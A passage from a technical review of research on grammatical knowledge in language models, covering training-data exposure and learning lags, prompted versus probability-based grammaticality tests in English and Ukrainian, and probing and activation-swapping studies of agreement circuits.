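On CLAMS, accuracy rose with every first language, and it rose less for languages less like English. But the English result involves no second language, and the Japanese gain is too small to distinguish from chance. The best evidence for transfer between languages comes from German, where accuracy rose 1.7 points, to a level not far above guessing. On MultiBLiMP, only the English gain was clear. Yamaguchi and colleagues are right to call the transfer partial, but it is also weak.

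The fourth column comes from an experiment on shared tokens. Related languages have many tokens in common, including names, numbers and parts of words. The researchers gave every English token in the second stage a new identity, so that the model had to relearn even "the" from scratch. The gain almost disappeared, including for models that had started with English. Keeping just 1,000 shared tokens restored it, to 5.8 points for English and 2.7 for German.

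Transfer in these models therefore requires shared vocabulary, but this doesn't show that the models stored the rule as a fact about particular words. With separate vocabularies, a model has to connect thousands of new word vectors to layers that can no longer change, and it may fail even if those layers could apply the rule to any language.

### When a rule appears during training

Researchers can also leave the training text alone and test the model repeatedly as it learns. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to separate memory from generalisation. Grokking is the improvement some networks show on new examples long after they have mastered their training examples. An ordinary language model has no separate set of training examples for agreement, so the researchers constructed one afterwards.

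For each BLiMP pair, they identified a critical phrase, the shortest continuous stretch that contains the changed word and the context needed to judge it. In "Raymond is selling this sketch", the phrase is "this sketch", which becomes "this sketches" in the ungrammatical version. They then searched the text the model was trained on during the period they studied. They counted a pair as exposed if either version of the phrase appeared there word for word, and as unexposed otherwise. Even for an unexposed pair, that text may have contained many other phrases that follow the same rule.

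They trained three transformers with 60 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps, about 200 million tokens, and tested them every 100 steps. The lag in the table is the number of steps between reaching 80% accuracy on the exposed pairs and reaching it on the unexposed pairs.

| Phenomenon | Example, with the wrong word in brackets | Exposed / unexposed pairs | Lag in steps | Runs with a significant lag |
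|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement | Raymond is selling this sketch [sketches]. | 873 / 127 | 100–500 | 2 of 3 |
| Subject–verb agreement, verb changed | Paula references [reference] Robert. | 383 / 617 | 300–500 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject–verb agreement, noun changed | The students [student] perform. | 476 / 524 | 300–900 | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past participles | The mushroom went [gone] bad. | 234 / 766 | 500–600 | 3 of 3 |
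| Raising with "there" | There is soon [willing] to be a cat existing. | 254 / 681 | 400–500 | 3 of 3 |

In all five phenomena, accuracy rose first on the exposed pairs. A lag of 500 steps corresponds to about 50 million tokens. To test whether the lags were due to chance, the researchers randomly divided the pairs into groups of the same sizes 1,000 times. These random splits rarely produced an equally long lag. In one run for the third phenomenon, accuracy on the unexposed pairs never reached 80%, so that run has no measured lag.

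The researchers selected the five phenomena from BLiMP's 67 paradigms. They excluded most paradigms because the models learned them too early or never learned them well, or because the sentences had no suitable phrase. Six remained, and the researchers set aside one, a second form of determiner–noun agreement, because it showed no lag in any run. The lag result should therefore be counted as five out of six.

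Word frequency could also explain the lag. Phrases that occur in web text tend to contain common words, which a model learns sooner. An unexposed pair may lag because "toil" is rare, not because the model must first generalise from phrases it has stored. Random splits of equal size can't exclude this, since they don't match the groups for word frequency. The design also relies on differences in exposure that already existed in the text, so it shows that exposure and early success go together but not that one causes the other. Filtered training, which would remove the exposed phrases before retraining the model, would be a stronger test.

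The relation to training loss is clearer. Here are the loss and the overall accuracy on two of the phenomena:

| Step | Training loss | Determiner–noun agreement | Subject–verb agreement, verb changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.59 | 21% | 54% |
| 200 | 6.78 | 17% | 51% |
| 400 | 5.59 | 44% | 64% |
| 600 | 4.91 | 72% | 82% |
| 2,000 | 4.00 | 90% | 90% |

Between steps 100 and 200, loss fell by 0.81, which more than halves perplexity, while accuracy on both phenomena got slightly worse. The 17% score on determiner–noun pairs is far below chance, so something in those pairs was leading the model to the wrong noun at this stage. Loss and accuracy both improved over the whole run, but no one could have predicted from the loss curve when the model would begin to apply either rule. Muckatira and colleagues also tracked how much more probable the grammatical sentence was, and this margin mostly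 rose over the same steps as accuracy, so the rise is not an effect of scoring each pair as right or wrong.

Researchers had already observed delayed generalisation of grammar in a more artificial setting. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained transformers on ambiguous question and tense tasks like those of Qin and colleagues. The models kept improving on sentences that only the hierarchical rule gets right long after they had stopped improving on new sentences of the kind seen in training. On the sentences that require the hierarchical rule, average accuracy rose from under 40% to nearly 90% for questions, and from under 50% to nearly 80% for tense.

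According to Murty and colleagues, ordinary transformers can pass these tests if they are trained for long enough. Earlier researchers had concluded otherwise because they stopped training when accuracy on familiar sentences levelled off. This saves computing time, but it ended their experiments before the models learned the rule. Some had also used networks with too few or too many layers, while models of intermediate depth did best. As with the LSTMs of 2016, researchers had drawn too strong a conclusion about a whole type of network from a failed test.

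Longer training isn't always enough, since Qin and colleagues found that some runs kept switching between the linear and hierarchical rules even though their accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. Both of these studies used small artificial datasets that the models read many times. In the web-text experiment, the models saw little text more than once, and their loss was still falling when the unexposed pairs caught up. The two kinds of delay may therefore have different causes, even though they look alike on a graph.

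### Cause, and the step to larger models

GPT-2 and Llama-3 differ in size, training text and tokeniser, so a difference between their scores can't be traced to any one of these. Filtered training and the retraining experiments of Dai and colleagues compare models that differ only in their training sentences. Dai and colleagues also delete sentences at random as a control, so a drop in accuracy larger than the control's comes from the particular sentences removed. It is harder to say which property of those sentences mattered, because removing 60,000 of them changes many things at once. Qin and colleagues come closer to isolating the property by varying a single construction, but they do so in a tiny artificial language.

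Such experiments take so much computation that researchers have to use small models. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models with only 67 million parameters each, which took about 5,700 GPU hours. Most research groups could not repeat this with models of tens of billions of parameters.

Dai and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether the results carry over to larger models. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry found in *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) that changes to the training data tend to affect small and large models in similar ways. But Grosse and colleagues found in 2023 that the text with the most influence on larger models shares fewer words with the test material. Larger models might therefore rely on the same kind of evidence but draw it from a wider range of sentences.

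*CxMP* (2026) provides some direct evidence on timing in larger models. It follows the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open model with published checkpoints. Their BLiMP scores rose relatively early in training, while their scores on pairs about the meaning of constructions took longer. This fits the early rise in the small models, but *CxMP* doesn't separate exposed from unexposed pairs in its BLiMP scores, so it can't show whether the lag exists at that size. If it does, it probably shrinks with training, since the large models in *FreqBLiMP* lost little accuracy on rare words.

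In the web-text experiment, the lag also appeared in models with 35 and 130 million parameters, but the smaller model reached 80% on the unexposed pairs sooner in most phenomena. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that limited capacity may force a small model to find general patterns earlier. However, they trained the larger model at half the smaller model's learning rate, which could also have slowed it down.

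Several researchers have reported that training a model on an artificial language, such as strings of matching brackets, before natural text improves its grammatical judgments. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) did not reproduce this improvement on BLiMP. The bracket training did help models retrieve material from earlier in a text, which improved their results on other tasks. Matching a closing bracket to a distant opening one may therefore teach a model to retrieve distant material without teaching it anything about sentence structure.

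## Asking models about grammar instead of measuring probabilities

Almost every test described so far requires the model's probabilities for words the researcher chose, which many commercial models don't provide. In 2023, OpenAI stopped returning log-probabilities for arbitrary tokens from one of its GPT-3.5 models. To test a model like this, a researcher has to ask it whether a sentence is grammatical or which of two sentences is better.

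Linguists ask people whether a sentence is grammatical, and a model can be asked the same question, but its answer depends on more than its knowledge of grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* gives the example of a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". That model could have learned the structure of English as well as any other model and still be unable to answer the question.

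### Hu and Levy's comparison

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares measuring a model's probabilities directly with prompting, which means asking the model questions about language. A direct test compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" immediately after "The keys to the cabinet", while a prompted test puts both words inside a question about which is more likely to come next. If a model's answers matched its predictions perfectly, the two verbs would have the same probabilities in both tests, but nothing in its training guarantees this.

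Hu and Levy tested three versions of Flan-T5, an open model from Google, with up to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The models had four tasks:

- predicting the last word of a sentence
- choosing the more plausible of two words, as in "The archer released the arrow [interview]"
- judging single sentences
- choosing the better sentence of a minimal pair

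The two grammar tasks used 735 pairs from BLiMP and from the suites that Hu, Gauthier and colleagues published in 2020. Each task had three differently worded prompts. Even with these prompts, the researchers measured the probabilities of the possible answers, such as "Yes" and "No", instead of having the model write a reply.

Measuring probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results, and the exceptions Hu and Levy list all come from the two word-level tasks. Prompted accuracy was higher when the prompt included both sentences than when it included only one. Prompted answers matched the direct probabilities less closely as the task became less like predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that failing a prompted test doesn't prove that a model lacks a rule. They left out chat models because OpenAI didn't provide those models' probabilities, and their prompts contained no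 worked examples, which might have helped.

### The dispute over yes-or-no judgments

Other researchers have treated prompted judgments as the fairer test. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked two GPT-3 models and an early ChatGPT whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. The sentences covered eight phenomena, and half were ungrammatical. They gave each model every sentence ten times. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the two before them.

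| Model | "Yes" answers | Accuracy | Grammatical sentences accepted | Ungrammatical sentences accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 60.0% | 59.0% | about 69% | about 51% |
| davinci3 | 89.1% | 55.6% | about 95% | about 84% |
| ChatGPT | 75.0% | 57.0% | about 82% | about 68% |

All three models were biased toward "yes", and none rejected ungrammatical sentences more often than chance. Eighty native speakers, ten for each phenomenon, were much more accurate on the ungrammatical sentences. The models also changed their answer in about 22% of cases when the same sentence came up again. The speakers' answers to ungrammatical sentences were more stable, and became more so with repetition.

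Some of the instability comes from how software draws answers. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, two random draws differ 32% of the time. Setting the temperature, which controls how random the draws are, to zero would produce "yes" every time without changing the model. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) attributes the stability of answers to this setting when prompts contained no examples. Dentella and colleagues used the default settings and argued that randomness should affect only how a model words an answer, not whether it is yes or no. Instability didn't cause the low accuracy, though. When Dentella and colleagues kept only each model's more frequent answer to a sentence, the share of "yes" answers rose to 85%.

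The bias matters more for interpreting the scores. davinci3 accepted most of the grammatical sentences and most of the ungrammatical ones, but it accepted the grammatical ones more often. A test of single sentences counts nearly all of its "yes" answers to ungrammatical sentences as errors. Comparing the probability of "yes" for two matched sentences cancels out a general bias toward "yes", and might have given the same model a much higher score.

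Hu, Mahowald and colleagues reanalysed the experiment in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024). They wrote a matched partner for each sentence and compared the probabilities of the two. By this measure, davinci2 and davinci3 scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except centre embedding, where people had scored only 47.1%. The size of the difference in surprisal also predicted how many people accepted a sentence, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67.

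They then repeated the prompted test, giving the models the same instructions as people. Dentella and colleagues had let the models answer freely, whereas people pressed C for correct or N for not correct. With the same instructions, the yes-bias disappeared in three of four models. davinci2 and davinci3 still performed near chance, but the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people. Some of the test's labels were doubtful, since 43% of the speakers had accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the test counts as ungrammatical.

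Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected in *Reply to Hu et al.* that fewer than half of the sentences in the paired test came from their experiment. They also raised the objection, discussed earlier, that grammaticality shouldn't require a comparison. Finally, they criticised the scoring of the prompted test, which counted the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as correct. This criticism is fair, but one example doesn't show how much the scores would change.

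The two groups' results for davinci2 and davinci3 conflict less than their dispute suggests. Both found that these models did poorly when asked about grammar, and the paired test showed that the models' probabilities still distinguished the sentences. The poor answers support Dentella and colleagues' claim that the models didn't judge sentences as people do, but not their claim that the models hadn't learned the rules. Dentella and colleagues anticipated this defence and argued that it makes the claim of human-like language ability unfalsifiable, because its supporters can reject any test that works for people. But models can also fail the probability test, as they did on centre embedding.

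### Asking in both orders

Asking a model to choose between two sentences has another problem, because the model may favour the first or second answer whatever the sentences are. Babarytskyi and colleagues measured this in November 2026 with 1,444 Ukrainian minimal pairs and 19 open-weight models of up to 12 billion parameters. They took the correct forms from the official 2019 orthography and from usage handbooks. Two of the researchers, both native speakers, judged a quarter of the pairs without seeing the answers and agreed with each other on 98.1%.

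The researchers first compared the total log-probabilities of the two sentences. They then labelled the sentences A and B, asked in Ukrainian which one followed the standard language, and compared the probabilities of the two letters. They asked about each pair twice, exchanging the sentences the second time. For each order, they calculated a margin:

m = log P(letter of the correct sentence) − log P(letter of the other sentence)

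A model passes the pair if the average of the two margins is above zero. Order consistency is the share of pairs for which both margins have the same sign, meaning the model chooses the same sentence in both orders. A model that picked letters at random would have an order consistency of about 50%, and one that always answered A would have 0%.

Ten of the 19 models were below 5%. They included seven of the eight base models, but only three of the 11 models with instruction tuning, a form of post-training on requests and suitable answers. These are some of the results:

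| Model | Instruction-tuned | Accuracy by probability | Prompted accuracy | Order consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Yes | 64.0% | 60.5% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 73.6% | 73.8% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Yes | 76.6% | 73.1% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | No | 80.1% | 84.6% | 19% |
| Lapa 12B, trained further on Ukrainian | No | 88.9% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Lapa 12B, trained further on Ukrainian | Yes | 88.6% | 98.6% | 57% |
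| MamayLM 4B, trained further on Ukrainian | Yes | 86.8% | 86.7% | 76% |

Instruction tuning mattered more than size, since an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion parameters was far more consistent than base models three times as large. Size still helped among the instruction-tuned models, as the two Llama rows show.

Babarytskyi and colleagues concluded that a prompted score from an inconsistent model measures its preference for a position, not its grammar. This is true of the answers a user would see, but less true of the averaged score. If a model gives A a probability of 0.9 when A is the correct sentence and 0.8 when A is the wrong one, its margins for the correct answer are ln 9, or about 2.20, and −ln 4, or about −1.39. They average 0.41, so the model passes even though it answered A both times. Its preference for A raises one margin and lowers the other by a similar amount, so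 the preference mostly cancels in the average. A model that responded only to position would therefore score about 50%, whereas the Gemma 3 12B base model scored 84.6%. That model evidently distinguished the sentences, but rarely strongly enough to change its answer.

This remedy cannot be used with a commercial model that returns only text. If the model always answers A, it scores 50% over the two orders, whatever it has learned.

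The researchers decided in advance to compare the two methods only for models with an order consistency above 60%. Four models qualified, and for three the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The fourth, Gemma 3 4B, did slightly better by probability, passing 10.4% of the pairs only with that method and 6.9% only with prompting. The advantage for probabilities was weaker than the one Hu and Levy found, but the study used only one question format.

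### The Ukrainian vocative

The Ukrainian test covered five areas of standard usage, with subject–verb agreement as a control. The scores in the table are averages over all 19 models.

| Phenomenon | Pairs | Total probability | Average per token | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 300 | 95.1% | 88.6% | 83.8% |
| Adjective agreement | 300 | 86.9% | 82.2% | 78.5% |
| Form of a noun after a number | 300 | 84.5% | 83.9% | 75.6% |
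| Case required by a verb | 60 | 76.8% | 66.4% | 64.8% |
| Expressions modelled on Russian | 184 | 77.3% | 64.9% | 68.1% |
| Vocative | 300 | 15.3% | 32.3% | 32.5% |

In Ukrainian, the name "Oleh" becomes "Olezhe" in the vocative, the form used to address someone, but most models gave "Oleh, come in" a higher probability than "Olezhe, come in". The 16 models without extra Ukrainian training averaged only 7.9% accuracy.

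Word length explains part of this result, since the vocative is 0.46 tokens longer on average. Dividing by the number of tokens raised the average to 32.3%, still well below chance. But this correction lowered the scores on all five other phenomena, and it can favour a word that ends in an easily predicted token, so it is not neutral either.

The position of the name may also matter. In "Olezhe, come in", a left-to-right model has to predict the name before any other word shows that someone is being addressed. Many sentences begin with a name as their subject, so "Oleh" is a likely first word whether or not the model has learned the vocative. The same problem affected the comparison of "No students" with "Most students". Comparing the probability of "come in" after each form of the name would help to separate knowledge of the vocative from how common each form is as a first word.

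Further training on Ukrainian text improved scores on the vocative. Lapa, which started from the Gemma 3 12B base model, scored 56.0%, up from the base model's 26.7%. MamayLM scored 51.0%, compared with 24.7% for Gemma 3 4B. Subject–verb agreement was already almost perfect in both cases and hardly changed. The Lapa comparison shows the effect of further training more clearly because MamayLM's developers also merged several models. With the correction for length, Lapa reached 95.0%, so it had learned to use the vocative even though its uncorrected score was close to chance.

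A score this far below 50% means that most models reliably prefer the other form. Babarytskyi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in expressions modelled on Russian. Models handled most of the 46 expressions well, but seven scored below 50%, and in those cases the models preferred a form that Ukrainian speakers commonly use. For "take an exam", accuracy was 41% in the multilingual models and 92% in the Ukrainian-trained ones. For "raise an issue", the Ukrainian-trained models did only slightly better, at 25% compared with 16%. The non-standard version of that phrase is normal in journalism, so additional Ukrainian text also contains more examples of it. This plausibly explains the small gain, but testing it would require counts from the models' training text.

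Such a model may have learned usage accurately and still fail a test of the official norm. Asking the model can reveal whether it has also learned the norm. The instruction-tuned version of Lapa scored 58% on the vocative pairs when measured by total probability. When prompted, it made so few errors on the whole test that it must have chosen the vocative in at least 93% of those pairs.

### Larger and newer models

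Measuring probabilities directly has no advantage over prompting in the largest open models. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 English pairs and eight prompts. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when measured by probability, while the larger ones were more accurate when prompted.

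The two methods often disagreed about individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was only about 0.25. If each method were right on 90% of pairs and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of pairs and kappa would be zero. At the same accuracy, a kappa of 0.25 would mean that they agreed on 86.5% of pairs.

Song and colleagues also tested whether prompted answers reflect a model's own probabilities. If so, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. They found no such advantage, even among the largest models. A correct prompted answer is therefore evidence of knowledge about grammar, but not a measurement of the probabilities the model uses to generate text.

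*FreqBLiMP* provides newer comparisons. White and Arase scored plain sentences and also tried two other methods. In one, they asked the model whether each sentence was acceptable and counted a pass if "yes" was more probable for the grammatical sentence than for the ungrammatical one. In the other, called in-template scoring, they scored each sentence after the statement "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable". *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* had compared nine methods in English and Chinese. It recommended both yes/no questions and in-template scoring, and found that they did best on different rules.

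| Model | Plain sentence | In template | Yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, base | 77.3% | 78.8% | 52.9% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 78.1% | 80.7% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 75.3% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 76.4% | 81.1% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, base | 77.4% | 80.0% | 81.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned | 58.9% | 66.2% | 88.3% |

After instruction tuning, Gemma 4 31B did far worse when tested by sentence probability but better when asked about grammaticality. White and Arase suggest that after such tuning, the probability of a bare sentence may reflect the model's training for dialogue more than grammaticality. The lower scores that Chen and Jumelet measured in the same model may therefore not show a loss of grammatical knowledge.

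*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) reports a similar reversal in a test of emphasis. If Mary gave both her teacher and her friend a book, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs, marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals and bold type, and tested 17 instruction-tuned models. Small models did better when the test compared the probabilities they assigned to the sentences. Gemma 4 31B did much better when asked to choose between the sentences, reaching 95.3% with one prompt.

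Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom produce capitals or bold type unless asked, so both sentences are improbable and comparing their probabilities is less reliable. In a prompt, the sentences are part of the input, so it doesn't matter how likely the model is to write them. To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual markings with random symbols around the emphasised word. As predicted, accuracy fell less when models were asked to choose between sentences than when the sentences' probabilities were compared. Yes-or-no questions about single sentences worked poorly, unlike in *FreqBLiMP*, so the best prompt may depend on the task.

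Researchers can't compare sentence probabilities in commercial models that hide them, but some have prompted these models for judgments instead. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes" over the correct "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes". Models often began by paraphrasing the sentences, which removed the difference they were supposed to judge. In *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026), five closed models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, caught 38 of 39 grammar errors in a set of 15 sentences, and GPT-5 caught all 39. The sample is small, and a count of errors caught doesn't include false alarms.

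These newer models may also reason before they answer. When limited to 1,500 tokens, GPT-5 used all of them on hidden reasoning for 15 of 20 sentences and returned no answer. A correct answer after reasoning shows that the model can find the error, but not that its next-word predictions would have avoided it.

### When each method is usable

For base models and small instruction-tuned ones, researchers should compare probabilities, because these models may fail a prompted test due to a bias toward one answer. For large instruction-tuned models with open weights, both prompting and probability comparison are worth using, because either can miss a distinction that the other detects.

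Prompting is the only option with a closed model, and a few precautions make it more informative. Showing both sentences usually works better than asking about one, if the researcher also asks with the order reversed and reports how often the model chooses the same sentence. For questions about single sentences, the researcher should report acceptance separately for grammatical and ungrammatical ones, because overall accuracy can hide a tendency to answer yes. A control such as simple agreement helps to show whether the model can do the task at all. With these precautions, high accuracy and consistency are good evidence that the model can recognise the error, but a failure remains ambiguous.

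The better method also depends on the purpose of the test. Someone choosing a model to proofread Ukrainian needs to know whether it can identify the standard form when asked. For a model that will write messages to customers, the probabilities are more relevant, because a model can choose "Olezhe" when asked and still address the customer as "Oleh".

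## Looking for the grammatical distinction inside the model

A model that passes tests on agreement, polarity items and islands may represent ungrammaticality in one general way, or it may have learned many separate shortcuts that each work for one kind of sentence. Its probabilities and prompted answers could be the same in either case, so researchers also examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. They can train a probe to test whether the activations contain some information, or change the activations to test whether the model uses it.

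### Training a probe

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used a very simple version called a mass-mean probe:

1. Collect the vectors of many grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and shift them all so that their overall average is zero.
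2. Average the vectors of each group separately and subtract the ungrammatical average from the grammatical one. The result is a direction, θ.
3. For a new sentence with vector x, multiply the matching numbers of θ and x and add up the products. If the sum is positive, classify the sentence as grammatical.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the averages are (2, 1) for grammatical sentences and (−2, −1) for ungrammatical ones. Then θ is (4, 2). A new sentence at (1, −1) scores 4 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 2, so the probe classifies it as grammatical.

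Li and Kim took each sentence's vector from the last layer at the closing punctuation mark, where the model has processed every word. They tested 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, usually fitting each probe to 1,600 sentences and repeating this with 100 random samples. They counted a probe as successful if it was at least five percentage points more accurate than probes fitted to shuffled labels and the difference was significant.

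If a model had only a separate shortcut for each kind of violation, a probe fitted to one kind should fail on others. Li and Kim fitted probes to example sentences from linguistics articles and a syntax textbook, then tested them on BLiMP's 67 paradigms. The probes succeeded on 13% of the paradigms for the smallest model and 94% for the largest.

In a stricter test, they fitted a probe to one BLiMP paradigm at a time and tested it on 40 paradigms. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe succeeded on 94% of the combinations of training and test paradigms. Excluding combinations in which both paradigms came from the same phenomenon lowered the success rate by only about two percentage points on average, so most of the success came from transfer between phenomena. The distinction also appeared at the word that made the sentence ungrammatical, but not at the word before it.

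The probes transfer broadly, but their accuracy is modest. In the five models with the strongest results, successful probes classified an average of 66.6% of English sentences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and Kim also tested five other languages, where the average was 61.4%. When they applied probes fitted to English to these languages, accuracy fell only slightly for the Llama models but sharply for OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, so the direction is not equally general in every model.

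### Ruling out probability and plausibility

Ungrammatical sentences tend to be improbable, so a probe might detect low probability instead of a violation. Li and Kim tested this by fitting probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability would have learned to label probable sentences ungrammatical, and would then have misclassified ordinary sentences. But accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

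This doesn't remove every probability cue, because a violation makes a particular word surprising in context even if the whole sentence is fairly probable. Another experiment partly addresses this by using pairs in which both sentences are implausible. A probe that detected any kind of oddness should have had trouble telling these sentences apart, but average accuracy was only 1.1 points lower than on plausible pairs.

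Li and Kim also fitted probes to differences in truth, plausibility and properties such as how easily people can picture a sentence. If φ is the direction of such a probe, they could remove its contribution from the grammar probe:

θ′ = θ − [(θ · φ) / (φ · φ)] × φ

The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products. If θ is (4, 2) and φ is (0, 1), the result is (4, 0). The adjusted probes worked almost as well as the originals. When Li and Kim instead removed the average direction of other grammar probes, accuracy fell to chance. So most of what the probes detected was shared among grammatical violations and separate from the other properties tested, although 11% of the grammar probes also succeeded on the non-grammatical distinctions.

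### Probes compared with sentence probabilities

Li and Kim compared probe scores and probabilities on the same BLiMP pairs, counting a pair as correct when the grammatical sentence scored higher. The probe's accuracy ranged from 13.4 points below that of probability to 6.9 points above it, and the probe did better relative to probability in larger models. The probe was more accurate on some paradigms in nearly every model, while probability was more accurate on others.

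Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a more flexible linear probe without using any minimal pairs. They took sentences from newspapers and books and made faulty copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They also chose the best layer for each model, which Li and Kim did not. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the average log-probability per token as the comparison:

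| BLiMP group | Probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 82% | 94% |
| Determiner–noun agreement | 91% | 98% |
| Polarity items | 68% | 80% |
| Islands | 70% | 74% |
| Quantifiers | 75% | 75% |
| Reflexive agreement | 98% | 96% |
| Ellipsis | 86% | 78% |

The probe had not been trained specifically on agreement errors, so its 94% score on subject–verb agreement is further evidence of a general distinction. But it did worse than probability on ellipsis, and on Dutch minimal pairs, where it scored 77% against 84%.

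The probe has a clearer advantage over probability when sentences aren't compared only within their pairs. On BLiMP, the chance that a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one was about 60% with Llama's probabilities and 76% with the probe. Leivada and colleagues had objected that a model's probabilities don't separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences without a comparison. The probe, which uses the model's activations, separates them better, but still incompletely. It was worse than probability at distinguishing plausible from implausible sentences, which is expected if it mainly detects grammar.

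None of this shows that a model uses information about grammaticality to predict the next word. Wang and colleagues trained a fairly successful probe on about ten randomly chosen activation values, so the information is available in many places. A network may compute something that correlates with grammaticality without using it for prediction.

### Swapping activations

To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change its activations and measure the effect on its output. For example, the sentence openings "The song the ministers admire" and "The songs the ministers admire" differ only in the subject's number, so the first should continue with a singular verb such as "is" and the second with a plural verb such as "are". The researcher runs the model on the plural opening and saves its activations, then runs it on the singular opening while replacing one component's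 activation with the saved one. If "are" becomes more probable relative to "is", the component influences the choice of verb.

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, express the effect as a share of the full difference between the two sentences. Let D be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is":

recovery = (D after the swap − D for the singular) / (D for the plural − D for the singular)

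If D is −2 for the singular version, 3 for the plural one and 1 after the swap, recovery is 3/5, or 60%. (These numbers are invented.)

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used this method on sentence openings such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". In Pythia-1B, they found a circuit, a set of components that together perform a task, made up of 18 of the model's roughly 131,000 neurons and one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and respond strongly to plural nouns. The attention head carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the position just before the verb, where the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb. Some of these make the wrong form more likely.

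Normally, the log-probability of the correct verb was 3.48 higher than that of the incorrect one. After the researchers swapped in the circuit's activations from the other sentence, the difference was −2.29, so the model usually preferred the wrong verb. The full difference between the two sentences is 6.96, so the swap reproduced 5.77/6.96, or 83%, of it. They also replaced the circuit's activations with average values, which removed 78% of the normal preference. The table shows both measures for other kinds of sentence:

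| Sentences | Preference lost with average values | Difference reproduced by the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase before the verb | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause before the verb | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause before the verb | 76% | 80% |
| No words between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Natural sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The researchers chose the circuit using only sentences with prepositional phrases, so its effect on the other constructions is strong evidence that the model doesn't use a separate shortcut for each. This internal evidence agrees with the black-box test, in which the model gave the right verb for both sentences in 94.8% of the pairs with prepositional phrases. Much of that success depends on a mechanism that carries the subject's number to the verb.

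The circuit is only part of the mechanism. Yao and colleagues selected some of its neurons by hand, and they found that a second attention head and neurons at the preposition also carry number information. The circuit also failed on templates with an added adverb, so it does not generalize even to all agreement sentences.

### How far the mechanisms are shared

Gidi and colleagues swapped the outputs of attention heads in models from five families, using verbs in 29 languages. Each model tended to rely on similar heads for languages that mark agreement on the verb. English resembled these languages more in the third person singular, where the verb takes an ending, than in other forms. The researchers used artificial prompts, asking for the "conjugation of the verb" followed by a pronoun, and kept only examples that the model got right. The results therefore don't show how models handle agreement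 in ordinary sentences or why they make mistakes.

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared many grammatical rules in seven models. For each BLiMP paradigm, they found the 1% of units (individual activation values) whose size differed most reliably between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They set these units to zero and tested the model on new pairs. Accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in a Gemma model, so in some models the selected units had little influence on which sentence the model preferred.

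Subject–verb, determiner–noun and reflexive agreement shared 15% to 23% of their selected units with one another, but only 6% to 8% with other phenomena. Random selection would give an overlap of 1%. No unit was selected for all 67 paradigms.

The two methods measure different things, so this result need not conflict with the broad transfer of Li and Kim's probes. A probe can combine weak signals from thousands of units, while Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected only the units that responded most. A model could have a general signal that a sentence is ungrammatical and still apply different rules through largely separate components. These results don't fit well with either a single mechanism for all of grammar or a separate shortcut for every construction.

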